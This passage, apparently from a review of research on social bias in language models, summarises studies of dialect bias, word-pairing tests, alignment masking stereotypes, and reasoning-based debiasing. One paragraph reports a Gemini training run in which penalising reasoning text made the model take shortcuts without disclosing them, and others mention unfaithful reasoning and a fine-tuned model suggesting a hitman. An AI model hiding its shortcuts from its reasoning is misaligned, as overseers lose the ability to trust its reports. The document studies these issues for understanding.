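All of these models are now old, but researchers still find dialect bias in newer ones. In October 2026 Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada won a best paper award for a study of ten open models. As Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports, they prepared 260 groups of sentences, each giving one meaning in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models rated the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour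 or roommate, which produced over half a million scores for words such as "trustworthy" and "shady". Abdullah and Orji found that models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. The earlier work could not separate a reaction to speakers' race from a reaction to the low prestige of their dialect. Including Nigerian Standard English addresses this weakness because it has high prestige in a country where nearly everyone is Black.

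Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests miss covert dialect bias because it lies in the probabilities of words, not in the model's final text. The text itself can also change. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, found that six models trained to follow instructions tended to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Alignment training may even contribute to such problems. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) traced the performance gap between standard English and other dialects through the stages of building a model, and found that it accumulates at several, including the training that follows pretraining.

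### Passing the direct test and failing the indirect one

Dialect is only one way to get past a model's trained caution. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. One test, BBQ, includes questions such as which of two people did something wrong, sometimes without enough information to tell. In 98% of those cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information. It also treated groups almost identically in 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions.

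The researchers then adapted the implicit association test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, define the score as:

bias = N(a, A)/N(a) + N(b, B)/N(b) − 1

List A contains the words stereotypically associated with group a, and list B contains those associated with group b. N(a, A) is the number of words from list A that the model assigned to group a, and N(a) is the total number of words it assigned to group a. The score is 1 if the model assigns every word to its stereotypical group, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if it assigns every word to the other group.

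In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven of 14 school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the girls' subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the boys' were in science and mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another test, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony", for a score of 1.

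Averaged across eight models, the associations were significant for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to score higher. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions that compared two people. In one test, GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. The models declined to answer about a fifth of the decision questions but none of the word lists, which suggests that the word lists did not resemble the prompts they had learned to refuse.

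One weakness of these tests is that they force a choice, while a real user might be happy for Julia and Ben to run both workshops together. A score above zero is also not always an error. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the same method to test whether models pair words such as "effective" with Western or traditional Chinese medicine, where a preference could reflect medical evidence. Scores can also change with how the model is used. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason first can lower them in some cases.

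The most serious problem is that the worst result, GPT-4's perfect score, may reflect associations with colour words more than with people. "Black" is a colour as well as a race, and English speakers have long used it for gloom and misfortune. Bai and colleagues found much weaker associations when they used African names instead.

### Making a model notice race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Both versions had the same pretraining, which removes the doubt about GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the direct test, the model had to rate how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect test, it had to pair the words itself.

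| Share of answers biased against "black" | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions (ideally 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Word pairing (ideally 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment training almost eliminated the bias in one test and made it much worse in the other. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure on the pairing test fell to 38.5%. A figure below 50% means the model leaned against the white names, as did the recent models in the résumé audits when names revealed an applicant's race. When the prompt stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6%, nearly the same as without that statement.

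This suggested that the aligned model was treating the words as colours. To check, Sun and colleagues ran a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, on a pairing prompt and saved its activations for "black" and "white". They then gave it a second prompt, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and inserted the saved activations in place of the blank. They measured how much this raised the probability of "colour" and subtracted how much it raised that of "race". For the aligned model the result was 0.188, almost identical to the 0.189 they got when the pairing prompt was openly about colour. With names it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the context was clear. The unaligned model's figure was −0.022, so its activations fitted both readings about equally well.

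Sun and colleagues propose that alignment training teaches a model to suppress stereotypes when its activations represent race, but also makes it less likely to represent race when the context is ambiguous. When the model doesn't represent race, nothing triggers the suppression. The researchers compare this to people who try to be fair by refusing to see race, and so fail to notice their own bias.

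The remedy is the opposite of concept erasure, because it makes the model represent race more. In one version, researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Pairings of "black" with weapons fell the most, from 90% to 57.5%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18 of 32.

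In the other version, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that paired an ambiguous question with an answer clearly about race. The table shows the results of training different layers. BBQ, the question-answering test that GPT-4 passed, is limited here to questions about Black and white people.

| | No extra training | Layers 1–20 | Layers 21–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased word pairings (ideally 50%) | 97.3% | 42.3% | 58.7% |
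| Biased answers to direct questions | 61.1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Biased answers on BBQ | 46.5% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Failed to give a clear answer | 0.7% | 3.7% | 17.4% |

Increasing the model's attention to race made its output less openly racist. Training the early layers also caused a smaller drop in how often the model answered.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody observed the safeguards switching on. The 8B model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions before the extra training, so its safeguards were weak even when race was obvious. The study covers two words in one family of models, and it counts a pairing as biased whenever someone could reasonably read it as racial. A critic could object that pairing "black" with "tragic" is not a judgment about people if the model interprets "black" as a colour.

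Even if the explanation is right, the remedy only improves masking. It helps the model recognise a stereotype and suppress it, but the association between "black" and guilt remains and can affect the output whenever the model fails to recognise it. The remedy might also be wrong for hiring, where Karvonen and Marks closed racial gaps by making race harder to read from the activations. Strengthening the representation of race could plausibly widen such gaps, and Sun and colleagues did not test their remedy on résumés.

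### A partisan model learns to give both sides

Tam made a similar before-and-after comparison of political opinions in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe to distinguish Republican from Democratic text, using the aligned model's layer 18 activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Positive scores indicate Republican text and negative scores Democratic text. Both versions of the model then completed 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be...".

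The unaligned model tended to take sides. It continued a prompt about abortion with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that universal public health insurance would be a disaster. It completed a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if the foundation were writing. The aligned model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

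Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Different features active across the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |
| The five policy features | Active on some prompts | Inactive on all prompts |

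The aligned model's scores are almost all slightly positive, which is the Republican side of the scale, but this doesn't show that the model leans Republican. Two thirds of the average score comes from a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used to build the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution comes from one that responds to numbered lists and formal citations, which Republicans used more in those tweets.

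When Tam artificially strengthened the policy features, the unaligned model wrote more partisan text, while the aligned model kept giving balanced answers. Tam calls the aligned model's neutrality functional rather than structural, concluding that alignment training disconnected the partisan patterns from the output without deleting them and that partisan output could be reactivated.

The study covers only one model. Tam trained the probe on the aligned version, so its scores for the unaligned version do not reliably measure how partisan that version's activations are. Some of the apparent narrowing could come from using the probe on a version it was not trained on. The changes in the text are clear and do not depend on the probe.

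The surviving structure may also not be a fault. A model that could no longer tell a Republican argument from a Democratic one could not summarise either, so a developer would want to keep that ability, whereas a false belief about an ethnic group has no such use. Tam's results show that alignment training can change what a model writes while leaving much of what it learned in place, but they do not show that what remains is mistaken.

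### What models write when nobody asks about bias

Word lists and probes are artificial, so they don't show whether these associations appear in ordinary writing. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest, and other models then recorded the character's age, religion, job and other characteristics.

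The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together at least twice as often as expected. For example, if 3% of all characters but 9% of rich characters were Jewish, being rich would triple the chance of being Jewish. They found 1,580 such associations and showed them to 247 people in the UK, who each rated a sample. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

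All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. Ten models made rich characters disproportionately Jewish, 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance, and all 23 put non-binary characters in the arts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations even though it had scored 99.7% on the BBQ bias benchmark. More capable models did no better than weaker ones.

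About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of these associations.

The models could also rate how harmful the associations were, and their ratings broadly agreed with the human panel's. But they rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. This difference would make sense if developers had concentrated on gender, as fairness research long has. Instructions helped only when they were specific. Forbidding stereotyped portrayals reduced the harmful associations, while encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not.

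*StereoTales* did not include unaligned versions of the models, so it can't show how much stereotyping alignment training had already removed. The raters were all in the UK and about 90% of them were white, so they probably overlooked some stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Some of the harmful associations may also match real statistics. The study does show that models that almost never choose a stereotype in a test still write stereotypes into fiction, where no single story looks wrong. An August 2026 article on the French technology site LeMagIT, *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)*, connected the study with a recent controversy over Gemini, which had reproduced biases that people judged racist.

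Trying to avoid one bias can also produce a new one. Melanie Walsh and colleagues at the University of Washington gave six models the opening of a children's story about a talking animal, such as a bear that has to go to the river. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that in 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Animals in popular children's books are mostly male too, but cats, ducks and birds are slightly more often female. In the models' stories, even cats were female only 7% of the time.

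Walsh suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when the prompt leaves gender open. The differences between models fit that idea. The open model Olmo 3 made only 12% of its animals male, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1, because it made 85% of them neutral. No model made more than 4% of its animals female. An auditor who counted only male characters would rate Olmo 3 by far the fairest of the six, even though it made hardly any characters female. Because Olmo 3 is open, researchers could test Walsh's suspicion by comparing its versions before and after alignment training.

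### Is better behaviour enough?

A developer could object that users see a model's answers, not its activations. On this view, a model that treats everyone fairly needs no further correction, whatever associations remain in its weights, just as an employer who grew up with stereotypes but never acts on them wrongs nobody. Tam's experiment gives this some support. A list of arguments serves a voter who asks about abortion better than a slogan does, even if the model could still have written the slogan. People who would have read a model's racist abuse also benefit when it stops producing it.

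But the objection assumes that the behaviour has changed everywhere, and often it has not, as when models convict more speakers of one dialect. Dan Jurafsky, one of Hofmann's co-authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that using language models to make decisions about people would directly harm speakers of African American English. The same problem arises with spoken language. In a University of Washington study that Schlosser (2026) describes in *Accent bias*, Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than they gave Americans and Britons reading the same script.

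The objection is stronger for a bias that exists only in word probabilities, as in the Dalhousie study. Suppose a model gives "unreliable" a probability of 2% for tenants who write standard English and 4% for those who write in a dialect. If a landlord's software always picks the most probable word, and that word is "reliable" for both groups, nobody is treated differently. If the software samples words according to their probabilities, it will call 200 more people unreliable in every 10,000 who write in the dialect than in every 10,000 who write standard English. None of them could tell from their own result that the dialect was the reason.

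Hofmann and colleagues add that alignment training can make such harm harder to notice, because developers usually test only for open prejudice and may take a drop in it as proof that the problem is solved. Orji advises testing a model on the dialects its users speak before releasing it to them.

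## Does step-by-step reasoning correct stereotyped judgments?

Alignment training often leaves a model's associations in place, so researchers have asked whether a model can override them by reasoning before it answers. The idea comes from psychology. People with egalitarian views are often still faster to pair unpleasant words with some groups than with others. One explanation is that people absorb the pairings they encounter most often, whether or not they believe them. On this account, a stereotype is a quick association that a person can reject by stopping to think.

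A language model can only deliberate in this way by writing. It produces a series of intermediate tokens, often called a chain of thought, and then an answer that depends on both the question and what it has just written. Some models do this when the prompt says "let's think step by step", while developers train reasoning models to do it routinely. The probability of answer y to question x is then an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might write:

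P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer 60% of the time when it answers immediately. When it reasons first, three quarters of its chains of reasoning question the stereotype, and these end in the stereotyped answer 20% of the time. The rest defend the stereotype and end in that answer 90% of the time. Overall, the model then gives the stereotyped answer 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 90% = 37.5% of the time. If only a quarter of the chains questioned the stereotype, the rate would be 72.5%, which is worse than without reasoning. Reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, so it can at best correct a judgment while leaving what the model has learned intact.

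### Fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones (2026) used Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test, where a score of 1 means fully stereotyped pairings and 0 means no association. They tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, running each test 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without.

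| Average score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The comparison is cleanest for Claude and Gemini, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. The Llama result is very weak evidence because the prompt called for step-by-step thinking but allowed only the word pairs as output, so the model probably didn't reason at all. Overall, reasoning clearly succeeded in one model, clearly failed in another, and probably succeeded in GPT.

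The GPT averages also don't match the scores that Apsel and Jones list for the individual stereotypes, which average 0.59 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. Both sets of figures show the score falling by about two thirds with reasoning.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average. With reasoning, Claude's score for associating men with power went from 0.70 to −0.25, and its score for body weight went from −0.13 to −0.72, which means it mostly attached the pleasant words to "fat". The average distance of Claude's scores from zero fell by about half, from 0.61 without reasoning to 0.32 with it, while the average in the table fell by more than two thirds.

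Scores fell far more for some stereotypes than for others. Claude's score for associating men with careers and women with family fell from 0.995 to 0.028, and its score for associating "black" with guilt fell from 0.978 to 0.160, but its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that "light" and "dark" have so many meanings unrelated to people that the models did not treat the test as one about race. This explanation fits Sun and colleagues' evidence that an aligned model often interprets "black" and "white" as colours.

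### A learned norm or a better inference?

Apsel and Jones had reason to expect reasoning to reduce stereotyping. In some psychology experiments, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings fit. They do fairly well by intuition but worse when they have to explain their thinking. Earlier research had found that language models also do worse on such tasks when they reason first. If stereotypes come from the same sort of statistical learning, reasoning should weaken them too.

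Reasoning should then also weaken associations that have nothing to do with people. Apsel and Jones tested this with words such as "cause" and "restore". Neither is good or bad in itself, but people mostly write about causing damage and restoring peace. When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of word as about equally pleasant, but in the pairing test they tended to match words like "restore" with "joy" and words like "cause" with "greed". Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model, and the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly.

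So reasoning does not seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it may instead bring in values from alignment training. Developers teach models not to link Black people with crime, but have no reason to do the same for "cause" and disaster. If this is right, reasoning applies a norm the model already has, and would do little against a stereotype the developers overlooked. The results for age partly fit this. Reasoning left Claude's preference for the young almost unchanged (0.904 to 0.887), and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 (0.752 against 0.467). But age was the only stereotype on which Gemini clearly improved, from 0.868 to 0.104.

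One weakness of the comparison with neutral words is that a model that pairs "cause" with "greed" has not made a mistake. The test requires a choice, and the pairing reflects how people use the word, so a model that reasons carefully might well give the same answer. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning does not suppress every association, but it does not show that reasoning fails to correct errors outside the social domain. Apsel and Jones also did not examine what the models wrote while reasoning, so they could not tell whether the models avoided the stereotype from the start or produced it and then changed the answer.

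Other results are less favourable. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found that chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly reduce stereotyped associations in ten models tested on medical topics. Stronger associations also predicted more discriminatory medical decisions, which suggests that the association scores matter outside the test. In the résumé experiments, a short written explanation closed the racial gaps, but they returned when the prompt told the models to be highly selective.

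### Do longer chains of reasoning reveal bias?

The length of a model's reasoning might be evidence of bias. In the implicit association test, people take longer to sort words when the pairings go against a stereotype. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) built a version for reasoning models that counts tokens instead of seconds. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

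Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two categories, then gives a rule for matching them. In half of the prompts the rule follows the usual association, for example by telling the model always to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family. The model has to apply the rule to one word, such as "Steve". In the other half the rule is reversed, so the correct answer for "Steve" is "family". Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with 20 different wordings on five models, for 12,920 prompts per model. The table shows how many more tokens the models used when the rule went against the usual association.

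| Extra reasoning tokens | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, career and family | +41% | +18% | +16% | +3% | −24% |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant (first of three tests) | +58% | +4% | +7% | +8% | −12% |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | +97% | +32% | +83% | +85% | +9% |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | +142% | +28% | +104% | +65% | +14% |

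The effect was largest in o3-mini, which used an average of 53% more tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, all except one about whether mental and physical illnesses are temporary or permanent. DeepSeek-R1 showed a difference in eight tests, but it was smaller. On race and gender, Claude used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

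*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes the main result as models taking longer over information that defies stereotypes, "just like humans". But the largest differences in the table don't involve people. Calling a wasp pleasant or a violin unpleasant is odd, and the models may take longer over any odd instruction. The models also don't judge anyone in this test, because the rule determines the correct answer.

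Dang, Li and colleagues (*The First Impression Problem*, 2026) offer an explanation that does not depend on prejudice. They find that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and reason for longer when later steps conflict with it. When they manually introduced such a guess, the amount of unnecessary reasoning changed accordingly. In Lee and Lai's test, "Steve" might prompt the guess "career", and the model would then need extra steps to reach "family".

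This explanation does not make the result harmless, because a first guess that links men with careers is still an association about gender. The token count shows that the association exists, but not whether the model would act on it when assessing a job applicant. Researchers could separate the effect of stereotypes from that of unfamiliarity by testing pairings that are equally rare in ordinary text but involve no social group.

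Safety training also complicates the token count. Claude's reasoning discussed the task's connection with bias in 88% of cases, and in 16% it mentioned the implicit association test by its initials. Claude also refused 21% of the prompts, almost all of them about race, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype. Because refusals were much longer than other answers, Lee and Lai left them out of their main results. Some of the tokens in the remaining answers may still reflect caution about a sensitive topic more than the difficulty of a pairing.

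### Stereotypes fill the gap when a text is hard to read

A stereotype can also affect an answer because the model has trouble understanding the question. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added mistakes common among English learners (wrong prepositions, articles, verb forms and spellings) to Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test about lawyers, assistants and other occupations. They made the same mistakes in both versions of each sentence, the one whose answer fits the gender stereotype and the one whose answer contradicts it.

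The researchers prompted five open models to reason step by step. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost when the mistakes affected about 30% of the words the researchers allowed to change. It includes two tasks where no stereotype competes with the right answer or the text states the answer outright.

| Task | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, answer contradicts the stereotype | 8.7 to 11.3 |
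| Pronouns, answer fits the stereotype | 3.5 to 5.8 |
| BBQ questions where the text states the answer | 0 to 4.6 |
| MMLU, the academic exam | 2.9 to 4.6 |

Mistakes lowered accuracy about twice as much when the right answer contradicted a stereotype as when it didn't. Real learners make mistakes in 10% to 20% of their words, and at 20%, accuracy still fell by about 6 to 7 points in the first case, compared with 3 in the second.

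A simple model of how a reader combines clues shows why. Suppose the structure of a sentence favours the right answer by 10 to 1, and a stereotype favours the stereotyped answer by 2 to 1. When the two clues agree, the odds of a right answer are 20 to 1, so the reader is right 95% of the time. When they conflict, the odds are 5 to 1, or 83%. Now suppose mistakes weaken the structural clue from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1. Accuracy falls to 91% (10 to 1) when the clues agree and 71% (2.5 to 1) when they conflict. That is a drop of 4 points when they agree and 12 when they conflict, although the stereotype is no stronger than before.

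Wrong prepositions did the most damage, which fits this explanation. They caused an average drop of 12.4 points when the answer contradicted the stereotype and 4.1 points when it fitted. Prepositions show how the people and things in a sentence are related, and the model needs this information to work out who "he" is.

In one example, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had to identify "him" in the sentence "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." It correctly answered "housekeeper" in all ten attempts, because the carpenter is the one helping. After the researchers added mistakes to the sentence, it answered "carpenter" in eight of ten attempts and wrote that a housekeeper is typically a woman. With the same mistakes but "her" in place of "him", it was right all ten times, so the sentence was still readable. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the stereotype here, since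 the model used the stereotype as one of its steps.

The effect was less consistent on other tests. It was weaker for race and religion, and some models moved in the opposite direction. In a test where models had to give a benefit to a man or a woman, all five already favoured the woman, and mistakes strengthened that preference in most of them. Marcuzzi and colleagues generated the mistakes with a program and did not check them against text written by real learners.

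They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on unrelated reasoning problems written with mistakes, and tested it on BBQ questions about gender. A stereotype score of 0 means no preference, and 100 means always choosing the stereotyped answer. When the questions contained mistakes, the original model's score rose from 17.3 to 25.2, while the retrained model's fell from 23.0 to 19.0. Training stopped mistakes from increasing the bias on this test, but the retrained model scored higher than the original on correctly written questions. It had learned to read text with mistakes better, which reduced the stereotype's influence on its answers without removing the stereotype.

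### Reasoning that defends the stereotype

A chain of thought can also lead a model towards a stereotype, because each step depends on the text before it and an early assumption can shape everything that follows. *Self-Debias* (2026), citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the model rationalises a stereotype it has already introduced. A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports similar evidence from later studies. In one, reasoning amplified social bias on the BBQ benchmark even when the logic was valid. In another, reasoning made models more confident in their answers to multiple-choice questions, whether or not those answers were right.

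In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested how step-by-step reasoning affects gender bias in five open models. Every question had a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an option such as "cannot be determined", which was always correct. The table shows how often the models chose the correct option in two of the four tests, without reasoning and then with it.

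| | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97% → 93% |
| QwQ (32B, trained to reason) | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% |

Reasoning helped the two models that did worst without it, and mostly made the others slightly worse. QwQ, the only model specifically trained to reason, declined the most. Pearman and colleagues suspect that models did well on BBQ, an older and widely used test, because they were already familiar with it. Some models' reasoning repeated sentences word for word from other BBQ questions. Openly biased statements appeared only in the reasoning about SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers say was released after the models' training data ended. Familiarity cannot fully explain the results, though, because Llama and Mistral also improved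 on that test.

The researchers used classifiers to examine more than 27,000 chains of reasoning. Logically sound chains were about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. Correct answers were more common when the model wrote that the question did not give enough information. This suggests that telling a model to check whether it has any evidence about the person is more useful than telling it to reason more carefully.

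Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's answer from its activations. The probes usually succeeded, whether or not the model reasoned step by step, and the team concludes that gender bias remains embedded in the model. This evidence is weak, and less convincing than the behavioural results, because any model's activations should contain information about the answer it is about to give, whether or not that answer is biased.

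Reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer, as Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations did in the résumé experiments. This can happen because the model learns to write its reasoning steps in the same way as its answers, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that the steps describe the computation accurately. Readers could see the error when Mistral's model justified "carpenter" with a gender stereotype, but a fluent argument about experience or skills is harder to challenge.

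### Training a model to question its first answer

If unguided reasoning can either reduce or reinforce stereotyped judgments, developers might teach a model how to reason about stereotypes. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. The exercises are to replace a stereotype with a fairer interpretation, imagine someone who defies it, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, and recall a good experience with a member of the group.

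Each exercise has three steps. In the first exercise, a model given the claim that women are too emotional to lead would identify the stereotype, explain why it is unreliable, and conclude that leadership depends on skill, experience and judgment. Raj and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of biased statements with replies of this kind.

They had models read the exercise instructions in the prompt, train on 500 of the examples, or answer first and then revise the answer by following the three steps. They compared these methods, and some combinations of them, with eleven existing methods, including BiasEdit, on three models and five bias tests.

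Revision worked best on all three models, with revision alone and revision after training taking the two highest average rankings. At its best, the approach reduced average bias, measured as the distance from an unbiased score, to 2%, while the model still answered 90% of ordinary reasoning questions correctly. Some competing methods reached similar bias scores but made the model much worse at those questions. Training on examples about gender alone also reduced bias on other subjects by up to 14.8%, which is encouraging because most corrections need examples of every stereotype they target.

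Training without revision brought only modest gains. Training had therefore changed the weights too little to correct the bias without revision, although 500 examples may have been too few. If a model depends on revision, the correction works only when someone asks for it, much as with methods that rewrite a text before a model reads it. Revision is also slower and more expensive because it requires a second answer every time.

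All five exercises worked about equally well, which makes it less clear why they work. In the exercise on good experiences, the model is trained on examples in which it recalls working with a talented non-binary colleague. That colleague never existed, and an invented memory is not evidence about anyone's ability, yet this exercise was among the most effective and carried over best to new subjects. The exercises may work because they share an instruction to notice and remove bias. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models now process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well.

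Training on written reasoning also risks changing what a model discloses more than what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run did not concern stereotypes, but a developer who penalised every mention of race in a hiring model's reasoning could similarly end up with a model that never mentions race but still bases decisions on it.

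## Can a model be taught to tell a stereotype from a fact?

A model can reason its way out of a stereotype only if it can recognise one. This is difficult because many stereotypes are also rough statistics. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), the linguist Philip Resnik argues that language models have no way to recognise stereotypes, and that no correction made after pretraining can properly give them one.

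### Three true sentences about nurses

Resnik gives three sentences that are all statistically true in the US today: nurses are health workers, they tend to wear blue on the job, and they will probably choose a dress for a formal event. The first is true by definition, so a nurse who doesn't work in health care is a contradiction. The second happens to be true, and nobody objects if a visitor uses it to guess who on a ward is a nurse. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who assumed that the woman in a dress was the nurse, rather than the man in a suit beside her, would cause offence, even though that guess is more likely to be right.

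Pretraining treats definitions, facts and stereotypes alike, because it rewards a model only for predicting text. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because most nurses are women, and both patterns help to predict the next word. The people who wrote the text knew grammar and some basic physics, but they also held stereotypes and false beliefs. Resnik thinks a model that predicts their writing well will almost inevitably absorb some of each.

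Resnik's definition of harmful bias compares two versions of one decision. In the first, the model uses everything it represents about the input. In the second, it uses the same representation without the information that would be wrong to use, such as a person's sex. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is:

D = KL(P(o | r) ‖ P(o | r′))

Here o is the output, r is the full representation and r′ is the permitted part. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a party guest is a nurse, but would give 40% if it could not tell the guest's sex. D is then about 0.08, and would be zero if sex made no difference. The preprint of Resnik's paper defines harmful bias as 1/D, which would make the bias infinite for a model that ignores sex. This looks like a slip, since D itself fits Resnik's description in words. The definition leaves open which information is wrong to use, and Resnik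 says the argument does not depend on the answer.

### Why Resnik doubts that feedback can fix it

Developers try to teach models such norms through human feedback. Resnik objects that this replaces the hidden biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a few raters, who follow instructions from the developer. Norms also change. Americans looked down on people who wore glasses during the Great Depression, and in 2020 a pandemic changed the etiquette of shaking hands within weeks. Preference training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, which protects everything it learned in pretraining, including the stereotypes.

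Developers also cannot foresee what else an adjustment will change. Resnik cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write malicious code. When a user complained about their husband, one of these models suggested hiring a hitman. Resnik compares correcting a model to squeezing a balloon, which makes it bulge somewhere else.

Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them, and suggests designing models that store a word's lasting meaning separately from its usual associations. For example, the lasting meaning of "nurse" does not include the person's sex.

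### Two replies

In a short comment, the writer Stephen Downes questions the premise that word patterns give a model no basis for telling a stereotype from a fact, saying that this is "not so clear to me". He gives no reason, but there is one to share his doubt. People write about male nurses without any sense of contradiction, but would have to explain a nurse who had nothing to do with health care. They also write complaints about patients who take a female doctor for a nurse. A model that predicts all of these sentences well has been exposed to evidence about meanings and norms.

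Resnik admits to having no proof that models fail to encode the distinction between stereotypes and facts, but asks critics for evidence that models do encode it. A model's own answers would not count as evidence, because a model can praise a group when asked about it and still judge people harshly for writing in that group's dialect.

The other reply is that later training may be able to teach norms even though prediction alone does not. Resnik's objections show that feedback is unreliable, not that it must fail. For example, the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model discourages a correction, but a large enough reward outweighs it. Resnik also limits the conclusion to general-purpose models that learn only from a huge, largely unselected body of text. It might not apply if a developer selected the text or added other kinds of evidence.

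### False medical claims about race

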